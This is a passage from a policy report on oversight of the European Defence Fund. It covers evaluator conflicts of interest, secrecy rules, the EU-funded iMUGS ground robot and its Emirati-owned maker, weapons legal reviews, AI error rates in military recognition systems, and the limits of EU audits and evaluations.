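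- O'Reilly's staff inspected nine internal notes on declared conflicts. Only two contained the full assessment that the code of conduct calls for.
- The Commission's contracts let it audit experts whose impartiality is in doubt. It had never done so.

About one candidate in six therefore reported a possible conflict, which is unsurprising in a field where most specialists have worked for a defence ministry or a large contractor. The figure shows that many candidates were frank, but not how many were not. In the three cases where the Commission had asked candidates for more information, the problem was an employer very probably already listed in their files. O'Reilly could not establish whether officials would catch a less obvious link, such as a brother on the board of a subsidiary.

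The Commission handled these cases better than it recorded them. In all nine inspected cases it removed the expert from at least the proposal in question, and in one case from the entire call. It could have been more lenient. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures that there are no conflicts of interest*, the letter that opened the inquiry, officials may keep an expert who works for an applicant if the expert's department is separate and highly autonomous and the pool of specialists is small. That exception could matter a great deal in a field with as few specialists as naval sonar.

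### What the Commission changed

O'Reilly closed the inquiry with two suggestions, which do not bind the Commission. The first was that candidates sign a detailed declaration of interests that includes family and financial ties, as the Commission already requires of outside members of its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of its impact assessments. The second was that officials use a template to assess and record every declared conflict in the same way.

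The European Commission accepted both suggestions. Its *Information from the Commission regarding the suggestions for improvement* explains that candidates will have to list their direct investments in defence companies and any relatives with links to the defence industry. DEFEND-S, the secure software through which DG DEFIS handles proposals, will compare the names with the members of each consortium. The Commission eventually wants it to search corporate websites and publication databases for undeclared links too. According to Anjinho (2025), in *Follow-up to the suggestions in the above-mentioned inquiry*, the Commission will also ask experts to give reasons for a conflict and will record those of candidates it excludes early. Teresa Anjinho, who succeeded O'Reilly, thanked the Commission for its "genuine efforts".

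The new check is a clear improvement on asking candidates whether they expect a conflict of interest, but it has gaps. Candidates do not have to state how much they have invested, so the software cannot distinguish a small holding from a large one. The requirement covers direct investments, which seems to leave out money in a fund that specialises in arms makers. Until the software can run its own searches, it will compare only the names candidates enter.

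Of the three attempts, only the Ombudsman's led to a change in how the Commission runs the Fund. It took two years and seven months, from O'Reilly's first letter to Anjinho's last, and dealt with the experts' independence rather than the quality of their judgement. Nobody has yet published an independent inspection of the ethics opinions.

Even the paperwork about the inquiry was hard to obtain. In *European Defence Fund and conflicts of interest* (Kayali, 2024), Politico reporter Laura Kayali asked the Commission for its correspondence with the Ombudsman and the notes behind it. The Commission first sent her two letters that, as she pointed out, had been public for months. She appealed at the end of April, and the Commission decided the appeal on 30 August, six months after registering her request.

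### The legal limits on disclosure

Regulation 1049/2001 grants a right of access to documents, with exceptions. Whether an appeal can succeed depends largely on which exception the Commission invokes, because a public interest in disclosure can outweigh some exceptions but not others.

| Exception | Can a public interest outweigh it? | Where the Commission relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Defence and military matters | No | Vredesactie's request, 2020 |
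| Commercial interests | Yes | Vredesactie's request, 2020 |
| Inspections and audits | Yes | An internal audit report on DG DEFIS, 2023 |
| Internal opinions and decision-making | Yes | ENAAT's request, 2024; reversed on appeal |

The second column explains much of the difference between the two campaigns. ENAAT could win by arguing that weapons research matters to the public. Vredesactie made a similar argument, but the defence exception does not allow it, and the EU courts give the institutions wide discretion to judge what would harm defence. Vredesactie's only usable argument was that the harm was hypothetical, and the Ombudsman disagreed after seeing the files. In the appeal over the audit report, which is named in AsktheEU's *Report on preparedness of DG DEFIS* (2023), the requester also argued that the Commission had to show a foreseeable risk.

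The governments of a project's participants set its security rules and, under Article 27 of the EDF Regulation, decide who counts as the originator of the classified information it generates. Under the EU's security rules, the originator of a document controls who else may read it. Governments usually want this power because their armed forces will depend on the technology, and some would not let their companies take part without it.

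Election alone does not give MEPs access to these files. Under a 2010 framework agreement, the Commission can pass confidential information to Parliament, where members who meet the security requirements may read it under supervision but not copy it. When the information comes from a member state, the Commission first needs that state's consent. If companies from four countries built the reconnaissance drone with its vehicle-labelling software, and the four governments were joint originators of the test results, a cleared MEP on SEDE might need all four to agree before finding out how many civilian lorries the software had flagged. Article 20 gives EU institutions a right to see research results for monitoring purposes, but it does not clearly override the need for consent.

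Written questions cannot get around the problem, because Parliament publishes the answers on its website, where foreign intelligence services can read them. A commissioner who knows a drone's error rate therefore has a good reason to leave it out, and the MEP cannot tell whether it is missing for that reason or because nobody measured it.

Companies can also keep some information from the public. If a consortium member wants to transfer ownership of EU-funded results to a company outside the Union, it must notify the Commission, which checks the transfer against EU security interests and can demand its money back. In reply to a question from Botenga, Kubilius (2025) wrote in *Parliamentary question* that such notifications "are not meant to be public" and that the Commission would need the recipient's consent to publish them. He did not offer Parliament a confidential briefing. If a firm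 sold target recognition software from an EU project to a company outside the Union, MEPs could learn of it from the press instead of the Commission.

The amendment to the Fund's law that took effect in late 2026 widened access for governments only. According to the recitals published by the Council of the European Union, member states that co-finance a development project had complained of too little access to its results. These states now have a right to study the results and judge whether their armed forces could use them, but the relevant recital does not mention parliaments. The new right may help safety indirectly, since a ministry that reads the test reports can refuse to buy a bad system.

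### How much secrecy the Fund needs

The Commission gave its strongest reason for secrecy in the Vredesactie case, when it told the Ombudsman that publishing the evaluations could expose vulnerabilities in technologies that were at an advanced stage and that member states were likely to use regardless of what the EU decided. AI makes this argument stronger. If a report stated that a tank recogniser fails when the crew hangs netting over the turret, any opposing army could use netting to defeat the software. The same report would be very useful to an overseer, because it would show where the system cannot be trusted. Much of the evidence about a weapon's safety is therefore also evidence about how to defeat it, and no disclosure rule will remove this conflict between secrecy and oversight.

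The case for protecting companies' information is weaker but real. Firms will put less into their proposals if they expect rivals to read them, and the experts will then have less to judge. The Commission went further in 2020, arguing that even information on a proposal's compliance with international law was commercially sensitive, partly because it could affect an applicant's public image. That reasoning would justify withholding any unfavourable legal finding. The Ombudsman did not rule on the point because the defence exception was enough to decide the case.

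Secrecy also causes problems for people who do not oppose defence research. Finabel (2024), a Brussels centre where European armies work on making their forces compatible, describes the Fund as opaque and says this makes systematic outside review difficult. Its concern is similar to Brunet's, but it comes from an organisation of the armies that will use the equipment.

Much of the information that MEPs and campaigners asked for would not help an enemy. Nobody could learn anything about a weapon from the number of conditional ethics clearances, or from a standard condition such as "test on a realistic share of civilian vehicles". The Commission published the number of ethics screenings and assessments in its 2025 interim evaluation without endangering anybody. Publishing a single rate of false alarms on civilian lorries is less harmful than publishing a description of what makes the software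 miss a tank, although officials could reasonably want to decide case by case whether to publish such a rate.

The Ombudsman's inspections offer a practical model for the remaining sensitive material. Her staff read confidential files on a sample of cases and published what was wrong with the procedure. In its published replies, the Commission has not complained of any leak. A few cleared MEPs from SEDE and ITRE could read a sample of ethics opinions and grant conditions each year in the same way. The Commission writes the conditions, so it would need a government's consent only where they contain that government's classified information. The test results that show whether a consortium has met the conditions would be harder to obtain, because governments would often be the originators.

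## From funded prototype to fielded weapon: the iMUGS ground robot

Most EU-funded weapons projects are hard to follow once the Commission has signed the grant, because the files are confidential. The integrated Modular Unmanned Ground System (iMUGS) is easier to follow, mainly because the company that led it, Milrem Robotics of Tallinn, advertises its products. The project ran from 2020 to 2023 under the European Defence Industrial Development Programme, one of the Fund's forerunners, and the Fund is now paying for a successor. Between the two projects, an arms group owned by the United Arab Emirates bought a stake in Milrem, and the Emirati armed forces ordered armed robots from the company.

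### A vehicle that follows soldiers

Thirteen companies and institutes from seven member states carried out iMUGS for €32.6 million, of which the EU paid about 93 percent, according to the European Commission's *EDIDP* (2022). They wanted a common architecture for connecting vehicles, radios, sensors and software, so that armies could mix equipment from different makers. They tested it on THeMIS, Milrem's uncrewed tracked vehicle.

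Engineers from Milrem, Diehl Defence, Nexter and Safran developed the vehicle's self-driving functions. In follow-me mode, it follows a soldier or another vehicle. With waypoint navigation, an operator marks points on a map and the vehicle drives from one to the next, steering around obstacles it detects. The consortium also showed software that detects and recognises objects during reconnaissance. This function is the most similar to the tank recogniser, because a commander may act on its output.

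In late 2022 French soldiers used three THeMIS vehicles in Versailles for reconnaissance, resupply and casualty evacuation. It was the project's fifth demonstration, after events in Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Belgium, and the consortium had spent weeks preparing the vehicles at Nexter's site. Two companies showed swarming, in which several vehicles coordinate their movements, only on video from their own simulators. A demonstration can show that a function works, usually under conditions the engineers have prepared for. The Commission's account does not mention how often a vehicle got stuck or the software misread an object.

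None of the missions involved an attack, so the funding ban on autonomous weapons would not have blocked them even if it had applied. But the governments behind the vehicle planned for weapons too. Ten of them ran a parallel project under Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), a framework for groups of member states to develop equipment together. PESCO's *Integrated Unmanned Ground System (iUGS)* (2025) lists fire support among the vehicle's possible tasks, along with transport and reconnaissance. Because a modular robot's stretcher can be swapped for a machine gun, a customer can choose the weapon long after the EU has paid to develop the vehicle's ability to drive.

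### An Emirati owner

In February 2023 the Emirati state-owned arms group Edge announced that it had bought a majority stake in Milrem, which the company's chief executive put at 50 percent, according to ERR News' *UAE investor buys majority stake in Estonian robotic vehicle manufacturer*. Riho Terras, an Estonian member of the European Parliament, stayed on as chair of Milrem's supervisory board. On entering Parliament he had said that he would keep this post and wanted a seat on ITRE, the committee that led the work on the Fund's law, according to ERR News' *Terras wants to work on economic issues in European Parliament*. MEPs may hold outside posts if they declare them, and neither article suggests that he misused his. Still, one of the MEPs best placed to know about an EU-funded robot was supervising the company that made it.

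The forerunner programme barred companies controlled by a non-EU country unless their home government guaranteed that the foreign owner would not harm the Union's security interests or gain access to project information. The Fund has the same exception, according to Defense News' *Estonian firm's takeover by Emirati group tests joint EU defense rules* (2023). The Commission examined Milrem's case from March to July 2023, and an EU official then told Gosselin-Malo (2023), in *EU issues verdict over Edge Group's takeover of Milrem Robotics*, that Estonia's guarantees made the company compliant. The project's final technical report had already closed in May, so the decision mattered mostly for Milrem's future grants.

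Under Article 9 of the EU regulation on the Fund, the guarantees must keep the foreign owner from obstructing the project or seeing sensitive information. The results must stay with the company and may leave the EU only with the home government's approval. These conditions protect Europe from losing the technology, but they do not make it safer to use. The Commission must inform the programme committee of each company it accepts on these terms, but it does not have to inform Parliament.

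### Armed robots and a second EU project

Two months after the Commission's decision, Milrem presented a THeMIS armed with loitering munitions, which are drones that search for a target and dive into it. Another Edge subsidiary makes the munitions and advertises that they can swarm. According to *Milrem to deliver dozens of military robots to UAE forces* (Gosselin-Malo, 2024), the Emirates ordered 40 THeMIS vehicles and 20 larger robots in January 2024. The larger robots and some of the THeMIS vehicles carry 30-millimetre guns. Shephard's *Milrem to supply large armed UGVs under a $200 million deal* gives the order a value about five times that of the iMUGS contract.

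The order does not show that EU-funded software went to the Gulf. Milrem had unveiled this generation of THeMIS in 2018, two years before iMUGS began, and it told Defense News that "clear legal boundaries" keep sensitive EU information from Edge. But engineers who have spent three years developing obstacle avoidance for THeMIS use that experience on their next order, and no outsider can check how much of the company's knowledge came from the EU project.

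Manufacturers liked to exhibit armed ground robots, but armies were slow to buy them until the war in Ukraine (Shephard, *Armed UGVs make an impact and become a mature reality*). THeMIS vehicles are in use in Ukraine, and a Dutch plant has built the first of more than 100 that the Netherlands has pledged (Sprenger, *Dutch plant for combat-zone robots offers fresh supply pipeline for Ukraine*, 2026). In 2026, Milrem signed cooperation agreements with firms including EOS Defence Systems, which makes remotely operated gun mounts, and the missile company Frankenburg Technologies (Shephard, *Milrem expands partnerships as it outlines NATO eastern flank defence plans*, 2026).

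The successor project, iMUGS2, has a budget of €55 million, of which the Fund pays nearly €50 million. Milrem again leads, now with 29 partners, including the Belgian gun maker FN Herstal. In its press release, published by Joint Forces News as *iMUGS Consortium Secures European Funding* (2025), the consortium promises "combat-ready" vehicles for infantry that also work where satellite navigation fails. This requirement pushes the engineers towards greater autonomy, because a robot that cannot rely on satellites or a steady radio link has to make more decisions itself.

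The partners started work in November 2025 and plan three demonstrations, the last a three-day exercise in Norway in 2028, according to Shephard's *Trans-European iMUGS2 uncrewed systems programme set for three-day exercise in 2028*. They are already considering an iMUGS3. When they applied, they aimed for deployment by 2030, according to Defensemirror.com's *European iMUGS2 Project Proposal Targets Next-Generation Unmanned Ground Systems* (2024).

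### Who checks the robot at each stage

| Stage | Who checks | What they look at | Public record for Milrem's robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | The Commission's project officer | The consortium's reports and demonstrations | Technical and performance reports went to DG DEFIS |
| Testing and certification | The companies, then a national authority | Whether the product meets its specifications | Demonstrations in five countries, without error rates |
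| Purchase | The buying ministry | Whether the product meets the contract | Milrem leads the trials with the Emirati forces |
| Weapons review | The buying or developing state's legal advisers | Whether international law forbids or restricts its use | PESCO and the Commission mention none |
| Export | The exporting state | The buyer and the likely use | Estonia's Strategic Goods Commission approves certain exports |
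| Use and updates | The army that operates it | Faults, accidents and new software | No published figures on errors |

The Fund can pay up to 80 percent of the basic cost of testing and certification. In certification, a national authority confirms that the product complies with the applicable rules. Before that, the developers must show that the design meets "specified requirements". If nobody has specified how often a recognition system may mistake a lorry for a tank, the product can pass every test without anyone measuring that error rate. The PESCO project's criteria for success were a working combination of crewed and uncrewed vehicles and the completion of design, prototyping and testing by 2023, with no required level of reliability.

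The manufacturer's role in the Emirati trials is common in arms purchases because the manufacturer knows a new vehicle best. But it lets the seller influence the conditions in which the customer first sees the product fail. The Pentagon has a separate testing office that reports to Congress, but the Fund has no equivalent.

### How a weapons review works

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Military lawyers usually conduct the review, working with engineers, doctors and officers. They start from a description of the weapon, its intended use and the test data. They then check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as treaties ban blinding lasers and, for the states that have joined, anti-personnel mines.

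If no specific ban applies, the reviewers turn to general rules. A weapon is unlawful if it is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, or if its users cannot direct it at a military target or limit its effects. The reviewers can approve the weapon, reject it or approve it with restrictions, such as use only in areas without civilians. The Protocol does not prescribe a review procedure, require states to publish the outcome or set up an international body to check it.

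More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but only a small minority are known to have a standing review procedure. They include Australia, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The United States has not joined but requires reviews under its own rules. The Emirates have joined and therefore must review the armed robots they ordered, but they are not known to conduct such reviews. Estonia has also joined, but it is debatable whether the Protocol requires a government to review a weapon that a private company on its territory develops for a foreign army.

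A project like iMUGS makes it harder to tell who is responsible. The duty begins with study and development, but companies from seven countries developed the system and the Commission paid most of the cost. Each government could reasonably wait until it wanted to buy something, but by then the engineers would have chosen the sensors, the training data and the operator's screen.

Software that learns from data adds further difficulties, because its effects depend on where it is used. A shell has roughly the same blast radius in Finland as in the Gulf, but a recogniser's error rate can change with the landscape and the local vehicles. Suppose testers show the recogniser 300 civilian vehicles and it flags none of them. They can be 95 percent confident only that the true false-alarm rate is below about 1 percent, which could still mean up to about 100 false alarms in a district with 10,000 civilian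 vehicles. This also assumes that the 300 test vehicles resemble those in the district.

A software update can make a weapon less accurate without prompting a new legal review. An army might retrain the recogniser to find tanks under camouflage netting, and the new version might wrongly flag 3 percent of civilian vehicles instead of 1 percent. In the same district, false alarms would rise from about 100 to 300. Reviewers generally re-examine a weapon after a significant modification, but if the ministry treats retraining as maintenance, no lawyer will see the new figure. One aim of iMUGS2 is to make it easier to add autonomous functions to old and new vehicles throughout their service lives, so armies will often have to decide whether a change needs a new review.

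### What EU law leaves to governments

The EU paid for almost all of iMUGS, but it has little say over what happens to results of this kind. Under Article 23 of the EDF Regulation, the Union does not own the products or technologies from the Fund's development actions and can claim no intellectual property rights in them. The companies can therefore combine the results with a weapon and sell them without a licence from Brussels. The rule has a sensible purpose, since companies and governments that pay part of the cost would hesitate to join a project if the Commission would own the designs.

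Access to test results is also narrower for development projects than for research. The Regulation provides for special reports on tests, which national authorities can read but parliaments cannot, only for research actions. Development actions like iMUGS2 have no such reports, even though their vehicles are much closer to the battlefield. In late 2026 governments gained the right to study the results of development projects they co-finance, which fills part of this gap, but members of their parliaments would still have to ask the ministry for them.

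Exports remain a national decision under Articles 20 and 23. Selling sixty finished robots does not trigger the duty to notify the Commission of a transfer of ownership outside the Union, because the buyer does not acquire the design. The duty also covers exclusive licences for research results, but not for development results, which are easier to turn into weapons.

EU governments have agreed on eight common criteria for arms exports, which each government applies itself. They include the buyer's respect for the laws of war and the risk that the weapons will be diverted. None concerns how reliably a weapon's software distinguishes soldiers from civilians, so an Estonian official could follow all eight without asking for a report on how the software performed in tests.

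The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, excludes systems that companies sell or governments use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". EU lawmakers reasoned that national security is the member states' responsibility and that international law is the better framework for lethal force. Civilian AI that the Act classifies as high-risk must meet requirements on training data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Milrem also makes the Multiscope, a vehicle for civilian work such as firefighting. If the company used the same navigation software in the Multiscope and its armed robot, the Act could apply to the civilian vehicle but not to the armed one.

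### Failures that appear after the tests

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a laboratory test cannot reveal most of a system's faults, which would make these omissions more serious. They are mainly Harvard researchers, with a co-author at the US Army War College, and they base their argument on earlier studies, not a new experiment. They list THeMIS among deployed military systems with AI and describe it as having autonomous navigation and "potentially" targeting, so they do not establish that it chooses targets.

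Simmons-Edler and colleagues are mainly concerned about distribution shift. A model's performance can drop sharply in conditions that its training examples did not cover, even when a person would consider the differences irrelevant. Testing can make this worse. If engineers keep adjusting a system until it does well on one test range, they may weaken it elsewhere, even in landscapes that were part of its training. The researchers give the example of a weapon tested only in temperate parts of Europe that then performs badly in the tropics.

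By the end of 2022, iMUGS had held demonstrations in five countries, all in northern or western Europe. Milrem's largest known order for armed robots came from the United Arab Emirates, a desert state. If the consortium's object recognition went into those robots, its published tests would be little evidence of how well it works in the desert. The Emirati trials may well have found and fixed any problems there, but European overseers would not know, because the results belong to a foreign army and a private company.

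Operators can hide the problem by trusting the system too much. Suppose the recogniser wrongly flags a hundred civilian vehicles and an officer checks each one. An officer who studies every image might reject 90 of them, leaving ten at risk. One who has seen the software get everything right for weeks in training might reject only half, leaving fifty. The software is identical in both cases, so a test would show the difference only if it included tired officers working at the speed of combat.

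Performance can also decline after an army starts using a system, because the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage while the model stays the same. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that operators may not notice this drift, and that current certification procedures, designed for conventional weapons, include few measures for it. They propose extra oversight for any system in which AI is essential and contributes to decisions on lethal force, even if a person makes the final decision. This would cover a THeMIS whose software identifies targets for its gun, but not one that only carries supplies. Whether the vehicle needs extra oversight would therefore depend on what an army attaches to it, which a grant officer in Brussels cannot know in advance.

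### Whether a research fund should be responsible

Governments can reasonably reply that a research fund does not buy, deploy or fire anything, that the Protocol binds states, and that a minister who sends a robot into a village has to answer for it at home. The Commission has no army or test range, and it does not know what tactics each customer has in mind for the vehicle. An EU safety certificate might even do harm if ministries relied on it and tested less themselves, because a robot that safely carries ammunition in Finland may be dangerous with a gun in a city.

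This reply is right about who must decide on use, but it leaves open who should produce the evidence. A buyer's lawyers can assess only the data that exist, and in a development project the consortium collects much of that data with EU money. The Commission could make it a condition of the grant that the consortium record the product's error rates in several landscapes and give them to any government that buys it. The buyer would still make the decision on the weapon. For foreign buyers, the exporting state would have to decide how much of the record to share.

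The Milrem takeover shows that such supervision is possible. The Commission examined a project it had already funded for months, and obtained guarantees from a government, because the law gave it a reason to check who controlled the company. It had no comparable duty to check how the robot performed.

Governments can still scrutinize iMUGS2 before it is deployed. The countries that help pay for prototypes and tests, or plan to buy the product, have to agree on its technical specifications. They could include a maximum false-alarm rate in the specifications and send the people who will conduct their weapons reviews to the 2028 exercise in Norway, two years before the planned deployment.

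## Auditors and evaluators: checks after the money is spent

Governments can write error limits into a project such as iMUGS2 before anyone builds the robot. Once the Commission has paid for the work, the EU relies on four checks. The European Court of Auditors, the Union's external auditor, examines how officials and recipients use EU money. The Commission's Internal Audit Service examines the Commission's own departments. The EDF Regulation requires the Commission to evaluate the Fund, and Parliament decides every year whether the Commission has managed the budget properly, a decision called discharge.

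### What follows from a bad finding

| Check | What it may examine | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|
| Court of Auditors | Whether EU spending was lawful and well managed, down to the companies that received it | Public recommendations, to which the Commission replies |
| Internal Audit Service | Whether Commission departments have sound systems and use them | An action plan, which a Commission committee follows up |
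| Evaluation | Whether the Fund works, at what cost, and whether the EU still needs it | Changes to the programme or its successor, if the Commission proposes them |
| Discharge | How the Commission carried out the whole budget | Observations that the Commission must act on, or a refusal |

Discharge is the only check that elected members decide. Parliament acts on a recommendation from the Council and bases its decision partly on the European Court of Auditors' annual report. The Commission must also submit a set of five reports, according to the European Commission's *Integrated Financial and Accountability Reporting 2025* (2026).

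The procedure is slow. According to the European Commission, Parliament decided on the 2024 budget on 29 April 2026, sixteen months after the year ended. The vote also covers the Commission's entire budget, so members who objected to one target recogniser would have to refuse discharge for farm subsidies and student exchanges as well. A refusal cancels no grants and recovers no money, but it can do political damage. Parliament refused discharge for the 1996 budget in December 1998, and the Commission under Jacques Santer resigned three months later, after independent experts reported on mismanagement. In an ordinary year, members have more influence through the resolution that accompanies the vote, because the Treaty obliges the Commission to act on their observations.

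### The Court's audit of the pilot programme

In April 2023, the European Court of Auditors published its first audit in the defence area, on the Preparatory Action on Defence Research, the €90 million pilot that preceded the European Defence Fund. The auditors examined whether the pilot had properly prepared the EU for a much larger budget, and analysed 12 of its 18 projects (European Court of Auditors, 2023).

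The auditors concluded that the Commission had learned some lessons, but that a lack of time and results had reduced the pilot's value as a test. Most of the projects were still running when the European Defence Fund started, according to the abstract published by European Sources Online. *Precursor to €8 billion European Defence Fund suffered delays*, in Research Professional News, reported that the auditors also criticised delays and a lack of planning for the use of results. The auditors recommended a long-term strategy to get more of the technology into use.

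The finding on timing also matters for safety, because Parliament and the Council settled the Fund's rules on ethics and monitoring in 2019, before the pilot could show which checks a defence research project needs in its later years. The finding on use is harder to apply to AI. Auditors would count it as a weakness if no army adopted a tank recogniser, but they would count one that confuses lorries with tanks as a success if an army adopted it, unless somebody also checked for errors.

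### An evaluation before any project had finished

The European Commission's interim evaluation, published in June 2025, covers the three years to July 2024. The Commission consulted about 330 organisations through questionnaires, position papers, meetings and workshops, and also used programme data, a contractor's studies and an economic model. The companies, institutes and ministries that take part in the Fund supplied much of the evidence.

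None of the Fund's 162 projects had finished, and the first had started only in early 2023. By the end of July 2024, payments had reached 14 percent. The EDF Regulation also sets no starting values or targets for its indicators, so the Commission had little to compare its figures with. When it asked participants about patents from their projects, nobody answered.

The evaluation is most informative about spending. It estimates that joint European spending on defence research rose from about €250 million in 2022 to €580 million in 2025. The Fund accounts for €300 million of that €330 million increase. Governments therefore did not cut their other joint research when EU money arrived, but they increased it only slightly.

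It also explains why the Fund has two budget figures. The law provides €9.453 billion, but about €2.2 billion of this goes to other programmes, including a satellite network, ammunition production and a new defence industry programme. The Commission usually quotes the remaining €7.3 billion.

Delays came mainly from the costs that the EU does not cover. Projects from the first three rounds needed about €760 million from governments or the companies themselves, a fifth of their eligible costs. The share rose from 12 percent in the 2021 round to 29 percent in 2023, as more projects began to build prototypes. Companies reported that no EU-funded defence project had all of this money in place when the grant was signed, and that some still lacked it years later. Governments often need more than two years to sign the necessary agreement with one another, partly because they disagree about intellectual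 property. The missing money could affect safety, since a consortium that runs short at the prototype stage has a reason to cut back on tests.

Half of the governments that answered a questionnaire were already buying results from the Fund or its forerunners, or expected to soon. The others thought it too early to tell. Companies doubted some of the promised purchases, because a ministry's letter of intent does not oblige it to buy anything.

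One of the Commission's success stories is AI4DEF, a project whose "autonomous surveillance and threat recognition solutions" Ukrainian forces now use. This is good evidence that soldiers find the software useful. The Commission does not report how soldiers check the software's warnings or how often it mistakes a harmless object for a threat, though there may be good reason to keep the error rate secret.

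Some efficiency gains can reduce opportunities for oversight. The Commission and the member states' experts needed 20 meetings to prepare the 2021 work programme and only six for 2025, while the adoption date moved from the end of June to the end of January. Companies gained three more months to write their proposals, but governments had fewer meetings at which to question a topic.

The evaluation's account of "technological challenges" is the closest it comes to examining how AI behaves. The Fund also used this type of competition for dialogue systems. Of the first two challenges, one dealt with detecting explosive devices and mines, and the other with software for human language. The Commission considers it too early to draw firm conclusions. On ethics, Article 29 of the EDF Regulation requires the evaluation to cover only how the procedures were carried out, and the Commission reported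 the numbers of screenings and assessments. According to a footnote, the Commission screens only proposals on the funding or reserve list in which the applicant or an official has flagged an ethical issue.

### The Scrutiny Board's reservations

Before publication, the draft went to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality control body. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2025) gave it a "positive with reservations" opinion on 5 May 2025, which meant that DG DEFIS had to correct the draft before consulting other departments. The Board had four main criticisms:

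- The draft did not turn the Fund's objectives into anything precise enough to measure.
- It gave too little assurance that the Commission was collecting the data it would need for the final evaluation, and its conclusions ignored the gaps.
- It did not present its findings in a way that allowed a sound judgement of the Fund's effectiveness and efficiency.
- Its conclusions did not reflect the analysis in a balanced way.

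The Board objected in particular to Rhomolo, an economic model the Commission had used to estimate the Fund's benefits. Rhomolo forecasts a programme's possible effects, so it cannot show actual results. The Board added that the model neglects the peculiarities of the defence market. DG DEFIS published the evaluation six weeks later. It kept an economic projection to complement its other evidence and acknowledged the lack of data at length.

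The Board also wanted the views of organisations that had not taken part in the Fund, and more use of flagship projects as early signs of success. Its opinion does not mention AI, ethics or safety, but the Board asked DG DEFIS to discuss whether the indicators in the EDF Regulation were still suitable or should change. The Commission could have used that request to propose an indicator for tests that the developers did not design.

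### Two internal audits

The Internal Audit Service first examined the Fund in 2022, before DG DEFIS had started any of its projects. It checked whether the department had designed adequate controls and was using those that already applied. According to the European Commission's published summary, the auditors praised the staff's experience and how officials prepared topics with governments. They also approved of the reports that officials write after each call, which cover ethics along with eligibility, scores and budgets.

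The summary contains one "very important" recommendation, on checking whether companies that claim to be small or medium-sized really are. A consortium can get a higher rate of funding by including small firms, and the agency that verifies their status lacked the capacity to check every risky case. DG DEFIS accepted the recommendation.

Alexander Fanta, a journalist at the investigative outlet Follow the Money, asked for the full report in August 2023. His correspondence, published on AsktheEU, shows that the Internal Audit Service refused, relying partly on a presumption that an audit report stays confidential until the auditor has confirmed the department has acted on it. Fanta appealed, arguing that secrecy cannot depend on an uncertain event that may be far off. The Commission extended its deadline to mid-November but did not decide the appeal until 28 February 2024. AsktheEU still lists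 the request as refused.

The full report could contain lesser findings that the public summary leaves out. The Commission's summaries of its 2025 audits expressly omit recommendations rated only "important". If the Commission followed the same practice in 2022, a modest criticism of the ethics procedure would not appear in the summary.

The second audit, in 2025, looked at how DG DEFIS manages the projects and makes interim payments. The auditors asked whether its controls were well designed, whether officials carried them out, and whether payments complied with the law. They made no recommendations, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026). This was an unusually good result, as about 80 percent of that year's audits found high remaining risks, according to the Commission's *Annual report to the Discharge Authority on internal audits* (2026). In a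 civilian innovation programme, the same auditors found officials approving awards before finishing their checks, sometimes for ineligible projects.

In the interim evaluation, DG DEFIS admitted that its officers cannot always read the results of classified projects. The audit result was probably still clean because the Internal Audit Service examines performance "in an indirect way", by checking whether a department has adequate systems for managing its risks. An officer who checks a consortium's report as the rules require, files the documents and approves a correct payment has done what these auditors test for. They would not normally ask whether the officer knew the project's results, such as how many lorries the software had flagged.

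### 286 staff and a divided audit mandate

The European Court of Auditors returned to the subject in September 2026 with a wider survey, *EU defence policy in the spotlight* (2026). It is a review, not an audit, and draws mainly on public information and discussions with EU bodies, NATO, industry and policy experts. It covers events from 2020 to July 2026. Eunews picked out debt and transparency as the review's main concerns.

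DG DEFIS had 286 staff in January 2026, 0.9 percent of the Commission's total. This was 77 more than in 2023, when almost half of its staff had no permanent post. Over the same period it took on new programmes for joint purchasing and the defence industry, and up to €150 billion in SAFE loans. The Court warns that this may strain financial control and the monitoring of results. It also recalls that DG DEFIS had itself foreseen "a lack of capacity to evaluate proposals properly" without the posts it needed for the Fund.

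In 2025 the Commission delegated more than 40 of the Fund's projects, worth about €300 million, to the European Defence Agency. The Court thinks that delegating projects in this way could ease DG DEFIS's staff shortage. But delegation also adds another organisation for outsiders to ask when they have a question about an AI project.

The review is clearest on the limits of audit and parliamentary control. The Court may audit the Fund and the SAFE loans, because the EU budget pays for the first and guarantees the second. It has no mandate to audit the costs of military operations that governments pay themselves, or the European Peace Facility, which Parliament does not formally oversee either. For example, the Fund might pay to develop a drone, a government might buy it from its own budget, and the Peace Facility might reimburse that government for giving it to Ukraine. The Court could audit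 the first step, national auditors the second and a separate set of auditors the third, but nobody could follow the drone's software through all three. The Court has asked to be the external auditor of every body that carries out EU policy. The Brussels Times' *EU auditors question Commission proposal for European Defence Industry Programme* reported that the Court had earlier called for clear audit rights in the new programme, particularly where Ukrainian authorities spend the money.

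Secrecy also limits what auditors can publish. International standards give them full access to the information they need, but the Court acknowledges that publishing a meaningful report is inherently difficult when much of the material is classified. The Court also had to leave the Fund out of its review's map of EU defence money by country because the Fund's data by country are not public.

### Whether auditors could examine an AI system

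The published aims of these audits don't mention AI safety or the ethics conditions in grants. Auditors have checked eligibility, payments, staffing, delays and the use of results. For the tank recogniser, they could confirm that the consortium hired 100 tanks and 100 lorries for its tests and claimed the correct price, but they would have no reason to ask why it hired so few lorries.

The auditors' mandates would allow them to do more. The Court examines whether spending is lawful, and Article 7 of the EDF Regulation makes ethics conditions part of the grant agreement. The Court could therefore sample grants with such conditions and find out whether anyone at the Commission had checked that they were met. It also examines whether spending is effective, which for a target recogniser surely includes how often it is wrong. The Internal Audit Service assesses the Commission's management systems,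 including the ethics review. The Service's charter guarantees it full access to the Commission's information and staff, but this would not cover test results that the Commission does not hold.

Auditors could review a drone project without being weapons engineers or repeating the tests. They would only need to establish whether the consortium had done the tests it promised and whether an official had read the results. A ministry's own testers and lawyers may be better judges of the drone itself, but auditors could hire a specialist for questions that need technical expertise.

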